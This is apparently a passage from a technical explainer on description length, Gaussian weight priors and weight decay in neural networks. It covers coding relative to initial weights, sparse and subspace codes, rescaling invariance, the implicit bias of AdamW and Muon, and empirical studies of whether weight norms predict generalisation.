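Computers generate random initial weights from a short seed, so Alice can send the seed in, say, 64 bits, and Bob can regenerate millions of initial weights exactly. She then needs to describe only how training changed them. The coding prior becomes a Gaussian centred on the initial weights, and the squared distance from those weights replaces the squared norm in the code length.

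An untrained network shows why it makes sense to measure from the initial weights. It performs about equally well on training data and new data because it has learned from neither, and its seed is enough to describe it. Yet a zero-centred code can give it a very long description. Dziugaite and Roy used initial weights with a root mean square of about 0.035. For their network with 471,000 weights, a zero-centred prior of that width would give the untrained weights a norm part of 235,000 nats. The trained network's KL divergence, measured from its initial weights, was 5,144 nats in total. A wider prior would reduce the norm part but increase the precision part.

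Dziugaite and Roy centred the prior on the random initial weights because of symmetry. Swapping two hidden units, along with all their connections, leaves the function unchanged, so a zero-centred prior spreads its probability over many copies of the same network. The random initial weights are closer to some of these copies than to others, and Dziugaite and Roy expected SGD to stay near the closer ones.

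In *Generalization in Deep Networks*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) measured how far SGD moves the weights from their initial values in networks with four hidden layers of various widths, trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. This distance mostly stayed constant or fell as the layers became wider, while the distance from zero grows as the square root of the width. The distance from the initial weights also rose with the proportion of random labels, as a measure of learned information should.

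The distance from the initial weights also grew with the size of the training set, roughly as n^0.25 to n^0.4 for correct labels, so the squared distance grew as n^0.5 to n^0.8. With a prior of fixed width, the part of the code length that depends on distance would grow more slowly than the number of labels, so it would add fewer bits per label as n increased. This leaves out the bits needed to specify the weights precisely. Nagarajan and Kolter could prove a guarantee independent of network width only for networks without nonlinear activations, and they leave open whether distance from the initial weights is enough to explain generalisation. Theorists are still working on the problem, and *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) notes that most earlier analyses ignored the initial weights.

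If the initial weights w₀ are the right centre, ordinary weight decay doesn't minimise the description length. The matching rule would pull each weight back towards its starting value:

new w = w − λ × (w − w₀) − α × gradient of the loss.

For a network fine-tuned from a pretrained model, the natural centre for the Gaussian is the pretrained weights. If Alice and Bob both have the pretrained model, only the changes need describing. LoRA works in a similar way, although it doesn't use a Gaussian code. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) describes LoRA as freezing the pretrained weights and training a pair of small matrices in each attention layer. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a pair of rank 8 contains 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The usefulness of such small updates suggests that the changes can have a short description, but it doesn't show that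 a Gaussian is the best code for them. The guarantee on new data also requires that the pretrained model hasn't already been trained on the fine-tuning examples, because otherwise the code would depend on the data.

### Is a Gaussian the right shape?

Engineers who compress language models without changing any weight have precisely measured how the weights are distributed. Many models store each weight in a 16-bit format called BF16, which uses one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent (the power of two that sets the weight's scale) and seven for the remaining digits. *70% Size, 100% Accuracy* (2025) reports that the sign and the digits are almost incompressible, while the exponent carries only about 2.6 bits of information.

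The exponents of real network weights have nearly the same entropy as those of Gaussian numbers. *LCT* (2026) reports 2.545 bits for Gaussian numbers and 2.58 to 2.70 for measured weights. *ZipServ* (2026) found 2.57 to 2.74 bits in language models. A Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, would give about 2.8. *To Compress or Not?* (2025) found similarly low entropies in image-generating models, lower than a very heavy-tailed distribution would produce. Entropy alone can't identify the shape of the weight distribution, but a Gaussian code for single weights evidently wastes few bits.

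These savings don't come from a small norm. Halving every weight only shifts the exponents and leaves their entropy unchanged, so a compressor that adapts to the model saves no more space than it did before.

Smaller networks show clearer departures from a Gaussian. Fortuin, Ober and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited*, trained image classifiers without weight decay so that no penalty would shape the weights. The weights of a fully connected network on MNIST had heavier tails than a Gaussian, and a Laplace distribution fitted them reasonably well. In a residual network on CIFAR-10, the early layers had somewhat heavy tails and the later ones were close to Gaussian. *Posterior and variational inference for deep neural networks with heavy-tailed weights* (2024) also notes that weights that start out Gaussian tend to develop heavier tails during training.

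If the weights follow a Laplace distribution and Alice codes them with the best-fitting Gaussian on a fine grid, the mismatch in shape wastes only 0.104 bits per weight. Over a million weights, that adds up to 104 kbits, well over half of what it takes to send the CIFAR-10 labels without a network.

The code's assumption that weights are independent also fails. Fortuin and colleagues found that neighbouring weights in a convolutional filter, a small patch of weights that slides across the image, tend to have similar values. A code that treats them separately encodes their shared information twice. If two weights have a correlation of 0.8, for example, coding them together saves 0.74 bits.

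Fortuin and colleagues then used these observations to choose priors. Heavy-tailed priors generally gave fully connected networks a lower test error than Gaussian priors did, and priors with correlated weights improved residual networks. With Gaussian priors, artificially narrowing the posterior often improves predictions, which shouldn't happen when the prior and the model of the labels are right. Heavy-tailed priors removed this anomaly in fully connected networks, but correlated priors made it slightly worse in residual networks, so a faulty prior can't be the whole explanation.

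### Mixtures and sparse codes

Nowlan and Hinton introduced mixtures of Gaussians as priors for neural networks in 1992, and Hinton and van Camp used one for their peptide network. Ullrich, Meeds and Welling revived these priors to compress larger networks in *Soft Weight-Sharing for Neural Network Compression* (2017).

Ullrich and colleagues started with a trained network and retrained it under a mixture of 17 Gaussians. One stayed centred at zero and had 99.9% of the probability. It takes about 10 bits just to indicate that a weight belongs to one of the other 16, so most weights moved to zero. The means and widths of those 16 adapted during retraining. They then replaced each weight with the mean of its Gaussian and stored the result in a compact format for matrices that are mostly zeros.

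| Network | Compression | Test error before | Test error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 64 times | 1.89% | 1.94% |
| Convolutional, MNIST | 162 times | 0.88% | 0.97% |
| Residual, CIFAR-10 | 45 times | 6.48% | 8.50% |

The weights of the two MNIST networks then take roughly 130 and 85 kbits, less than the 199 kbits needed to encode the labels without a network. The residual network still takes about 1,900 kbits, more than eleven times as many as the CIFAR-10 labels. During retraining, Ullrich and colleagues multiplied the term for the weights' description length by 0.005, so they weren't minimising the actual description length. Hinton and van Camp also had to reduce this term, but only early in training.

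The length of a sparse code depends mainly on how many weights aren't zero. Barth and von Petersenn (2025), in *Efficient compression of neural networks and datasets*, defend this choice by arguing that any prior over the weights must itself be described, which requires another prior, and so on until one reaches a uniform code. They conclude that the number of non-zero weights is the fundamental measure of complexity. This is a weak argument against a Gaussian, because its width takes only 32 bits to send. A sparse code also needs bits to encode the positions of the non-zero weights.

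Their results make a better case. They trained transformers, the standard architecture for language models, on Wikipedia text and added the size of the model to the size of the compressed text. The sparse model started with 308 million weights. They trained it with an absolute-value penalty, deleted the small weights, and continued training without the penalty.

| Total size in megabytes | 300 MB of text | 1,232 MB | 6,160 MB |
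|---|---|---|---|
| 308 million weights, no penalty | 1,270 | 1,410 | 2,060 |
| 25 million weights, no penalty | 146 | 306 | 1,080 |
| 4 million weights, no penalty | 70 | 254 | 1,130 |
| Sparse model | 61 | 214 | 971 |

Most of the improvement on the shortest text comes from using a smaller network. Sparsity then shortens the best plain description by 10% to 16%, depending on the text. The comparison doesn't include a Gaussian code, but when Barth and von Petersenn added a squared-norm penalty to one of their sparse methods, it usually didn't help.

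They also trained networks on artificial data generated by a small network, so they knew a simple description existed. Compression improved predictions when data were scarce. Test loss was lowest at a slightly larger model size than the one that gave the shortest total description.

Barth and von Petersenn argue that prequential coding compresses better than sending a final model only if the loss falls quickly, and that it typically falls too slowly for large language models such as LLaMA. So the large advantage that Blier and Ollivier found on images may not carry over to text.

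### Random subspaces

The random-subspace code in Blier and Ollivier's table describes the weights as

w = w₀ + Aφ,

where w₀ is the set of random initial weights, A is a random matrix and φ is a short list of numbers. Bob can generate w₀ and A from a seed, so Alice sends only φ. In 2018, Chunyuan Li and colleagues found that 290 numbers were enough for a convolutional network to reach 90% accuracy on MNIST. At 32 bits each, they take 9,280 bits.

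Lotfi and colleagues, whose bounds rest on the same kind of code, shortened it further. Their best MNIST bound used a network of 0.38 kilobytes, or about 3.1 kbits. The prequential message is longer, at 4.10 kbits, but it includes the labels, which probably take more bits to encode when the network is compressed so heavily. For ImageNet, their network took 46.3 kilobytes, or about 380 kbits, whereas the labels take about 12,000 kbits without a network.

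A subspace code is compatible with a Gaussian prior. If Alice codes the numbers in φ with a zero-centred Gaussian, she is implicitly using a Gaussian prior over all the weights, centred on their initial values and with very strong correlations between them. When the columns of A have length 1 and are nearly perpendicular, the sum of the squares of φ is close to the squared distance of the weights from their initial values. The penalty is still quadratic, but it depends on this distance instead of the norm of the weights, and Alice needs bits for the precision of only 290 numbers instead of tens of thousands.

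## What happens when the norm can change without changing the network's function?

In most modern networks, many settings of the weights compute exactly the same function, and their squared norms can differ greatly. A Gaussian code therefore assigns many different description lengths to the same function, even though the error on new data is identical for all of these settings.

### Rescaling a ReLU unit

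Suppose a hidden unit has one incoming weight a, one outgoing weight b, and a rectified linear (ReLU) activation function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Multiplying a by a positive number and dividing b by the same number doesn't change the unit's contribution to the output. The pairs (4, 0.25) and (1, 1) therefore compute the same function, but their squared norms are 16.06 and 2. Under a zero-centred Gaussian code with s = 1, the first pair takes about 10 more bits to encode.

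Alice can rescale the unit before she sends it, so she can pick the pair of weights with the shortest code. For a fixed product ab, the sum a² + b² is smallest when the two weights are equal in magnitude, where it equals 2|ab|. If the unit has several incoming weights, the Euclidean norm of that weight vector replaces |a|. In a chain of three weights with a fixed product abc, the smallest squared norm is 3|abc|^(2/3).

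The squared norm acts as an absolute-value penalty on the product ab of a unit's incoming and outgoing weights when the weights are rescaled to minimize it. Williams showed that a squared penalty doesn't hold a single weight at zero, because the penalty's gradient vanishes there. In a product, the gradient of the data term vanishes too, since changing a has an effect proportional to b. If the data term's slope with respect to ab is smaller in magnitude than the absolute-value penalty's slope, a = b = 0 is a local minimum. Weight decay can therefore remove whole units from a ReLU network, even though it doesn't remove weights from a linear model.

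Theorists also rescale networks in their proofs. To derive the spectral-norm bound, Yi and colleagues explain, they first rescale the layers of a ReLU network until all have the same spectral norm. This leaves the outputs and the complexity Φ unchanged, because the product of the spectral norms and each layer's ratio of squared norm to squared spectral norm stay the same. Rescaling a single unit inside a layer can still change Φ.

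### Path norms

The path norm, which Dziugaite and Roy tested in one of their bounds, stays the same even when we rescale single units, because the changes cancel in the product of the weights along each path. It equals 1 for both (4, 0.25) and (1, 1). *A Path-Norm Toolkit for Modern Networks* (Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues, 2023) extends it to ReLU networks with biases, pooling and shortcut connections, though not to the attention layers of language models. To compute it for a plain ReLU network, we replace every weight by its absolute value, set every input to 1, run the network once and add up the outputs.

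For a network with one output, the path norm is never larger than the product of the layers' norms, where a layer's norm is the largest sum of absolute weights into any of its units. The product can be much larger. Suppose one hidden unit has an incoming weight of 1,000 and an outgoing weight of 0, while another has an incoming weight of 0 and an outgoing weight of 1,000. The path norm is zero and the network outputs zero for every input, but the product of the layer norms is a million.

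A bound can avoid this ambiguity and still be loose. Gonon and colleagues computed their path-norm bound for a ResNet18 residual network trained on ImageNet, and it was about 30 orders of magnitude too large to match the observed generalisation gap. For sparse versions of the network, the bound fell by up to 13 orders of magnitude. The path norm also isn't a code length, because it doesn't measure how many bits it takes to send the weights.

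### Weights that can shrink for free

Normalisation layers create a more serious problem. Batch normalisation takes the signal entering a unit, subtracts its mean over a batch of examples and divides by its standard deviation. If we halve all the weights that produce the signal, the mean and standard deviation also halve, so the normalised signal does not change. No other weight has to grow to compensate. Layer normalisation, which computes these statistics across the units of a layer, has the same property if we rescale the layer's whole weight matrix.

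The weights before a normalisation layer can therefore shrink towards zero without worsening the fit. In *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization*, Van Laarhoven (2017) concluded that the squared-norm penalty has no regularising effect on such weights, because it makes them smaller without making the function simpler.

The simple Gaussian code gets shorter as the weights shrink. In the example with 1,000 weights, a root mean square of 0.1 and s = 0.1, the norm term is 721 bits. If the weights feed a normalisation layer and Alice divides them all by ten, the norm term falls to 7 bits. But this saving depends on keeping the old grid. Its spacing of 0.001 is now a tenth of a typical weight, so rounding could change the function noticeably. A grid ten times finer would restore the accuracy, but it would add 3,322 bits, far more than the 714 that Alice saved.

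Bits-back coding includes this cost automatically. If a weight's mean m shrinks by some factor, the noise v that it tolerates shrinks by the same factor, so the precision part of the KL divergence grows while the norm part falls. Let M be the average of m² + v² over the weights. Multiplying all the means and tolerances by c gives a total of

½ × sum of [c²(m² + v²)/s² − 1 + ln(s²/(c²v²))] nats.

The derivative with respect to c is zero when c² = s²/M, that is, when the rescaled weights, noise included, are as wide as the prior. Substituting this value gives

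sum of ½ ln(M/v²) nats.

The prior width s has dropped out, and so has the overall scale of the weights, since M and v² grow or shrink together. Only relative precision counts. Here are the description lengths of four networks, each with 1,000 weights that feed a normalisation layer:

| Root mean square of m | Tolerated noise v | Bits at the original scale, s = 0.1 | Bits at the best scale |
|---|---|---|---|
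| 0.05 | 0.05 | 639 | 500 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 721 | 500 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 1,180 | 1,161 |
| 0.05 | 0.001 | 6,103 | 5,644 |

The networks in the first two rows could be the same network at two scales, and at the best scale both take the same number of bits. Shrinking the weights to a tenth of their best size adds 2.6 bits per weight, so weights that approach zero never get the shortest description under this code.

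For the ReLU unit with one incoming and one outgoing weight, the balanced pair is best under bits-back coding, as it is under the simple code. Moving from (1, 1) to (4, 0.25) makes one tolerance four times as large and the other a quarter as large, so the changes in the precision parts cancel. The two codes disagree when the numbers of incoming and outgoing weights, p and q, differ. The simple code is shortest when both groups have the same squared norm, but the bits-back code is shortest when the incoming sum of m² + v² exceeds the outgoing sum by (p − q)s², because a larger tolerance saves more bits in the group with more weights.

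### Rescaling also changes flatness

Flatness also changes under rescaling, so it can't replace the norm. Moving from (1, 1) to (4, 0.25) divides the curvature of the loss along a by 16 and multiplies the curvature along b by 16. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) proves that if a minimum of a ReLU network has some curvature, there is another minimum, as sharp as we like, that makes the same predictions and so generalises equally well.

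Hochreiter and Schmidhuber described a flat minimum as a large connected region of weights with nearly constant error. Dinh and colleagues show that if we measure the region's size by volume, every minimum of a ReLU network is infinitely flat. When a network has equally many weights on both sides of its hidden layer, the proof starts with a small box of acceptable weights around the minimum. Rescaling by a large enough factor moves the box so that it doesn't overlap the original, without changing its volume. Repeating this gives infinitely many separate boxes, all within one connected region. When the two sides have different numbers of weights, rescaling can make a single box as large as we like.

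Under weight normalisation, which divides a unit's weight vector by its length, every minimum has equivalents that are arbitrarily sharp or arbitrarily flat. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's penalty of −log Δ per weight would then fall without limit as the weights grew, whereas the squared norm falls as they shrink. The KL divergence includes both penalties, so its minimum is at an intermediate weight scale.

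Dinh and colleagues trace the problem to the Bayesian argument for flat minima, which goes back to Hinton and van Camp. Flatness depends on how we parametrise the network, but the KL divergence doesn't, as long as we transform the prior along with the posterior. But Alice's prior stays fixed while she rescales the weights, so the length of her message changes, and she has to search for the best scale.

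Other researchers have instead made the flatness measures invariant to rescaling. *Minimum sharpness* (2021) takes the smallest total curvature over all rescalings. For two layers with total curvatures T₁ and T₂, this is 2√(T₁T₂), the same kind of minimum as 2|ab|. This invariance is necessary but may not be enough, because *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) points out that measures with the same invariance can still differ in how closely they track generalisation.

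### Why the norm doesn't fall to zero

Weight decay can shrink the weights before a normalisation layer without changing the network's function, but gradient steps keep them from reaching zero. Changing the length of the weight vector doesn't change the loss, so the gradient is at right angles to the vector, and by Pythagoras' theorem every gradient step makes the vector longer. Halving the weights also doubles the gradient, so gradient steps lengthen the vector faster as it shrinks, until growth and decay balance.

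Most training programs now multiply the decay by the learning rate α, so each step shrinks the weights by a factor of 1 − ακ. The decay coefficient κ is typically 0.1 for language models, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). (In the rule given at the start, λ = ακ.) Let G be the typical length of the gradient when the weight vector has length 1. With plain SGD, each step adds α²G²/(squared norm) to the squared norm and removes about 2ακ × (squared norm). The two are equal when

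(squared norm)² = αG²/(2κ).

Van Laarhoven derived this balance from a simple model of random gradients. The network's function depends only on the direction of the weights, so he also worked out how fast that direction changes. This effective learning rate is α divided by the squared norm for SGD, and α divided by the norm for Adam. Weight decay shrinks the weights, so their direction changes faster. At the balance point, the effective learning rate for SGD is √(2ακ)/G. Van Laarhoven's paper gives the square root of α/κ rather than of ακ, but substituting his formula for the norm gives the product. The product also fits his finding that the best learning rate for SGD is inversely proportional to κ.

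Some optimisers make updates of roughly constant length, such as AdamW, the version of Adam that shrinks the weights directly. For these, a similar calculation gives a relative step of √(2ακ). With α = 0.001 and κ = 0.1, each update moves the weights by 1.4% of their length. The calculation assumes that successive updates are independent and at right angles to the weights. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025) cautions that the calculation doesn't accurately predict the norm during real training, but the balance point is still informative.

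The norm of such a layer therefore reflects the training settings. With AdamW, quadrupling α doubles the norm at the balance point. This makes the norm term of the simple code four times as long, for reasons unrelated to the function's complexity. *Learnable Multipliers* (2026) treats this as a defect, because the optimiser's settings dictate a scale that the network should learn from the data. It proposes attaching trainable multipliers to the weight matrices.

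### Where the benefit comes from in image classifiers

Weight decay helps networks with normalisation layers. Zhang and colleagues trained a 32-layer residual network on CIFAR-100 (small images in 100 classes), and weight decay raised its test accuracy from 73.6% to 77.7%. Only the top layer lacked batch normalisation, so it was the only layer where shrinking the weights could limit the function. Yet applying weight decay to the top layer alone made almost no difference, and most of the gain came from applying it to the other layers.

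They then trained a network without weight decay and, after each epoch (one pass over the data), rescaled every normalised layer to the norm it had in the network with decay. Rescaling doesn't change the network's predictions, only the effective learning rate afterwards. It recovered almost all of the gain from weight decay, and adding decay to the top layer recovered the rest. Without decay or rescaling, the growing weights reduced the effective learning rate by a factor of ten within 50 epochs.

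A higher effective learning rate makes the weight updates noisier, which many researchers believe steers training towards functions that generalise better. The two other mechanisms that Zhang and colleagues identified involve K-FAC, an optimiser that uses estimates of the curvature. With K-FAC, weight decay approximately penalises how strongly the outputs react to changes in the inputs, and it keeps a stabilising term from becoming too large relative to the curvature estimates. In their networks without batch normalisation, weight decay raised accuracy with SGD by one to two percentage points. The size of the weights does affect the function in those networks, so the coding argument could still explain some of the gain.

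A result from D'Angelo and colleagues is harder to reconcile with it. They trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with the same weight decay but different initial learning rates, then lowered the learning rate to the same small value in every run. The networks ended with the same training loss and the same norm, so the simple code gives them equal total lengths, but their test errors differed. The lowest came from a large initial learning rate. Across many settings on a larger image collection, the test error depended mainly on the product ακ.

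D'Angelo and colleagues explain this through gradient noise. Without weight decay, the network can keep lowering its cross-entropy by enlarging its weights, and the noise fades as the loss approaches zero. Weight decay combined with a large learning rate keeps the loss higher, so the noise persists. They conjecture that this noise acts as a penalty on the network's Jacobian, which measures how sensitive its outputs are to changes in the weights.

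This suggests a different link between weight decay and compression. A network that trains well under large relative steps presumably also tolerates a lot of relative noise in its weights, which shortens the bits-back description of a normalised layer. Weight decay might then shorten the description by making the weights more tolerant of noise, even when their norm doesn't affect the network's function. This is speculation, since these experiments didn't measure description lengths.

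### What AdamW and Muon minimise

AdamW breaks the link between decay and the Gaussian prior even in layers without normalisation. Adam divides a running average g of each weight's gradient by r, the root mean square of its recent gradients. AdamW leaves the decay out of this division:

new w = w − α × g/r − ακ × w = w − (α/r) × (g + κrw).

The right-hand side looks like an Adam step on a loss with the penalty ½κrw², whose strength differs from weight to weight. If r were constant, the penalty would correspond to a Gaussian code with a separate width for each weight, s² = 1/(nκr), where n is the number of training examples. Weights with large gradients would have narrow priors. But r changes during training and depends on the labels, so Alice and Bob can't agree on these widths beforehand. Musat (2026) also notes in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* that decoupled decay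 breaks the classical Bayesian interpretation.

Xie and Li (2024), in *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, worked out what AdamW minimises instead. They assume that it computes each gradient on the full training set, that its settings satisfy some mild conditions and that the weights converge. The limit then meets the standard first-order conditions for minimising the original loss with every weight between −1/κ and 1/κ. If a weight's gradient settles at a non-zero value, the ratio g/r approaches 1 or −1, so the weight can come to rest only where κw has size 1, at the edge of the allowed range. A weight that rests inside the range must therefore have a gradient of zero.

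Within that range, the size of a weight is not penalized. The matching code is uniform. With κ = 0.1, it covers values from −10 to 10 and uses the same number of bits for a weight of 0 as for a weight of 5, so a smaller squared norm does not shorten the description. Practical training uses small batches and stops long before convergence, and most weights are far smaller than 10, so the balance between noise and decay probably influences the norm more than this limit does.

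Muon, a newer optimiser used to train several large language models, leads to a different constraint. It updates each weight matrix as a whole, using the averaged gradient matrix with all its singular values (the factors by which it stretches inputs along its main directions) set to 1. *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (Chen, Li and Liu, 2025) shows that Muon with decoupled decay minimises the loss subject to a spectral norm of at most 1/κ for each matrix. The paper's convergence result also covers noisy gradients, under suitable conditions on the learning rate. *Muon as a Residual Connection* (2026) reports that Sfyraki and Wang reached a similar conclusion in 2025. They identified Muon with decay as a version of the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, which repeatedly moves part of the way towards the most promising extreme point of the allowed region.

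A limit on the spectral norm only weakly limits the squared norm. With κ = 0.1, a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix may have one nonzero singular value of 10 and a squared norm of 100, or 1,000 singular values of 10 and a squared norm of 100,000. Decay still has a visible effect in practice. Without it, spectral norms drift upward under Muon. *Muown* (Lion, Hübler and colleagues, 2026) traces this drift to growing row lengths and proposes controlling those lengths directly.

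Xie and Li prove more generally that if an optimiser always takes the steepest step of length 1 in some norm, adding decoupled decay limits that same norm of the weights to 1/κ. The shape of the constraint therefore depends on how the optimiser measures steps, and it matches the squared norm only if that measure is ordinary Euclidean length.

### Weight decay in language models

Language models often see each piece of training text only about once, so they have little opportunity to overfit. D'Angelo and colleagues trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, this way and found almost no generalisation gap even without weight decay. Weight decay still lowered the final training loss. A penalty that trades fit for simplicity should raise the training loss, so the benefit of weight decay here must come from better optimisation.

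To test this, they trained the model without decay but adjusted the learning rate at every step so that its ratio to the norm matched that of a run with decay. The whole loss curve then matched too, but only when they stored numbers with 32 bits. In the 16-bit BF16 format, the adjusted run diverged. Weight decay also prevented divergence in ordinary BF16 training at a learning rate of 0.001, where all three runs without decay failed. Two kinds of network are too few to establish D’Angelo and colleagues' conclusion that weight decay is never useful as an explicit regulariser, and strong decay brings larger gains when training repeats scarce data many times.

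Weight decay improves single-pass training slightly. For a model with 130 million weights, *Revisiting the Adam-SGD Gap in LLM Pre-Training* (2026) reports a validation loss of 3.112 without weight decay and 3.096 with the best coefficient, 0.2.

In *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) repeated the matching experiment far more precisely. The two runs in each pair had very different learning rates and norms but the same ratio of learning rate to norm at every step. The models had between 100 million and a billion weights, and the optimisers included AdamW and Muon. In each of 26 comparisons, the average difference between the loss curves was below 0.005, while changing only the random seed in one configuration shifted the curve by 0.011 to 0.016. In a separate test, removing weight decay and adjusting only the learning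 rate reproduced the original curve to within 0.0048.

Transformers aren't exactly invariant to rescaling, because their shortcut connections, embeddings and output layers all depend on scale, so exact invariance can't explain these results. When Liu and colleagues stopped training the multipliers in the normalisation layers, which brings the model closer to exact invariance, the match became about 3.5 times worse. They don't establish the mechanism.

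If weight decay matters only through the effective learning rate, one could fix the norm and set that rate directly. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called Hyperball, which keeps the norm of each attention and feed-forward matrix at its initial value and fixes the length of each update. For a network with 1.2 billion weights, AdamW needed 20% to 30% more training text to match Muon with Hyperball, but only about 10% more to match Muon with weight decay. Hyperball never changes the norm term for these matrices, so the improvement can't come from reducing it.

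Very small norms can even harm training. In five transformer designs, *Weight-norm Criticality* (2026) found that stronger weight decay caused more frequent loss spikes. Norms also tend to shrink late in training, because their balance point under AdamW and Muon depends on α/κ, and the learning rate α usually falls towards the end. As the weights shrink, their gradients grow. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) recommends lowering κ in proportion to α, as Aaron Defazio had proposed earlier, which keeps α/κ and therefore the balance point constant. Thinking Machines Lab followed the same rule when it trained its large model Inkling using Muon and a decay step proportional to the square of the learning rate.

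## Do networks with smaller norms turn out simpler and predict better?

The coding argument combines three claims that experiments can test separately: weight decay improves predictions on new data, a small norm predicts a small generalisation gap, and a small norm means a short code. The evidence for the first claim is much stronger than for the other two.

### How much does weight decay help?

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, replaced the labels of CIFAR-10 with random ones and trained several standard networks on them. Inception, a convolutional network with 1.6 million weights, fitted all 50,000 random labels. Its accuracy on new images was 9.8%, about the same as guessing. On ImageNet, a larger version fitted 95% of more than a million random labels. The same architecture predicts well after training on true labels,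 so its good predictions can't be explained by a limit on the labellings it can fit, as theorists had often explained them.

Weight decay at its usual strength doesn't prevent memorisation either. Inception and the fully connected networks still fitted every random CIFAR-10 label with weight decay, although AlexNet, an older convolutional network, did not. Inception's fit is unsurprising in coding terms, because the random labels contain 166,000 bits, which is only 0.1 bits per weight. A mild penalty on large weights still lets the network store that much.

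Zhang and colleagues trained networks on correctly labeled images with and without weight decay, then compared their test accuracy. They used no dropout or data augmentation (training on randomly altered copies of the images) in these runs.

| Network and data | With weight decay | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Inception, CIFAR-10 | 86.0% | 85.8% |
| Inception without batch normalisation, CIFAR-10 | 83.0% | 82.0% |
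| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 77.4% | 76.1% |
| Three hidden layers, CIFAR-10 | 53.4% | 52.4% |
| One hidden layer, CIFAR-10 | 50.4% | 50.5% |
| Larger Inception, ImageNet | 67.2% | 59.8% |

Weight decay made little difference on CIFAR-10 but a substantial one on ImageNet, where data augmentation alone helped even more (73.0%). Every network predicted far better than chance without weight decay, so the penalty can't be the main reason they generalise.

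Training can still favor small weights without the penalty. Zhang and colleagues show this for linear models whose weights start at zero. Each step of SGD adds a multiple of a training input to the weights, so the weights never gain a component at right angles to all the inputs. Such a component would raise the norm without affecting the fit. So if SGD fits the training data exactly, it finds the exact fit with the smallest norm.

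They then tested whether this smallest norm predicts accuracy. A linear model on a very large set of features computed from the MNIST images had a norm of about 220 and a test error of 1.2%. After they preprocessed the images with a wavelet filter, the norm rose to 390 and the error fell to 0.6%. This is a weak counterexample to the coding argument, because that argument compares networks with the same architecture and inputs, and the weights in these two models multiply different features.

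Weight decay helps more when data are scarce, as with the language models trained for 96 passes over the same billion tokens. In 2025, Konwoo Kim and colleagues studied how best to train on a fixed 200 million tokens with unlimited computing power. At ordinary settings, adding passes or weights eventually led to overfitting. The best weight decay was about 30 times the standard value, and with it performance kept improving as models grew larger.

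The coding argument predicts the direction of this result, because a Gaussian prior of fixed width implies stronger decay when there are fewer examples. But it can't predict the factor of 30, partly because AdamW's decay doesn't correspond to a fixed Gaussian prior. The result also concerns a training setting, so it doesn't show whether a finished network with a smaller norm will predict better than one with a larger norm.

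### Ranking thousands of networks by their norms

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) tested that directly. They chose three values for each of seven settings: batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, optimiser, weight decay and width. They trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for each of the 2,187 combinations, stopping when the cross-entropy reached 0.01. Repeats and a second dataset brought the total to more than 10,000 networks. All of them fitted the training data about equally well, as the coding argument requires, but their generalisation gaps differed widely.

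For each of more than 40 measures, they checked how often the network with the higher value also had the larger gap. They scored each measure with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of networks ranked correctly minus the share ranked wrongly. A perfect measure scores 1, and random guessing scores 0 on average.

| Measure | All settings vary | Only weight decay varies | Only dropout varies |
|---|---|---|---|
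| Norm of the weights | 0.07 | 0.12 | −0.52 |
| Distance from the initial weights | −0.26 | −0.67 | −0.83 |
| Bound based on spectral norms | −0.54 | −0.07 | −0.76 |
| Path norm | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Sharpness relative to weight size | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.15 |
| The setting itself (more is better) | – | 0.74 | 0.97 |

Across all the networks, the norm ranked about 54% of pairs correctly. This figure was so low partly because more dropout reduced the gap but increased the norm.

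The weight decay column compares networks that differed only in weight decay. The network with stronger decay had the smaller gap in about 87% of pairs, but the network with the smaller norm had the smaller gap in only 56%. If stronger decay had always produced a smaller norm, these two scores would be identical, so weight decay must have helped in many cases where it didn't reduce the measured norm. Batch normalisation makes the norm of the raw weights arbitrary, but Jiang and colleagues avoided this problem by folding each normalisation layer into the preceding weights before measuring the norm.

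They also checked how well the norm predicts the gap once some of the training settings are known. In the worst case, knowing which of two networks has the larger norm removed only 0.4% of the uncertainty about which has the larger gap, compared with 5.4% for relative sharpness.

The distance from the initial weights did worse than the norm, and its correlation stayed negative among networks trained without weight decay. This is a problem for the idea of centring the Gaussian code on the initial weights. That code may still be much shorter than one centred on zero, but a smaller distance didn't go with better predictions among these networks.

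The best measure in the table, relative sharpness, depends on how far the weights can move, in proportion to their size, before the training error reaches 10%. It resembles the precision part of the bits-back code, which for weights before a normalisation layer depends only on relative precision. Jiang and colleagues also tried a PAC-Bayes measure that divides the norm by the amount of noise the weights tolerate, and dropping the norm made no significant difference. These experiments therefore support the precision part of the Gaussian description length more than the size part.

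An average over many settings can hide consistent failures, so Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues looked for the worst case in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020). They compared pairs of networks that differed in only one setting (learning rate, depth, width, dataset or size of the training set), with ten random seeds for each. They discarded pairs whose generalization gaps differed by too little to rule out noise, which left 328 of the 4,000 width comparisons. In all, they evaluated 24 measures on 1.6 million rankings.

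For every measure, the study found at least one change of setting where the measure predicted the wrong direction with every seed. This test is severe, because a single failure among thousands of comparisons is enough. Norms did better than the other measures when only the learning rate changed. The study didn't vary weight decay, so it doesn't show whether the norm explains the benefit of decay.

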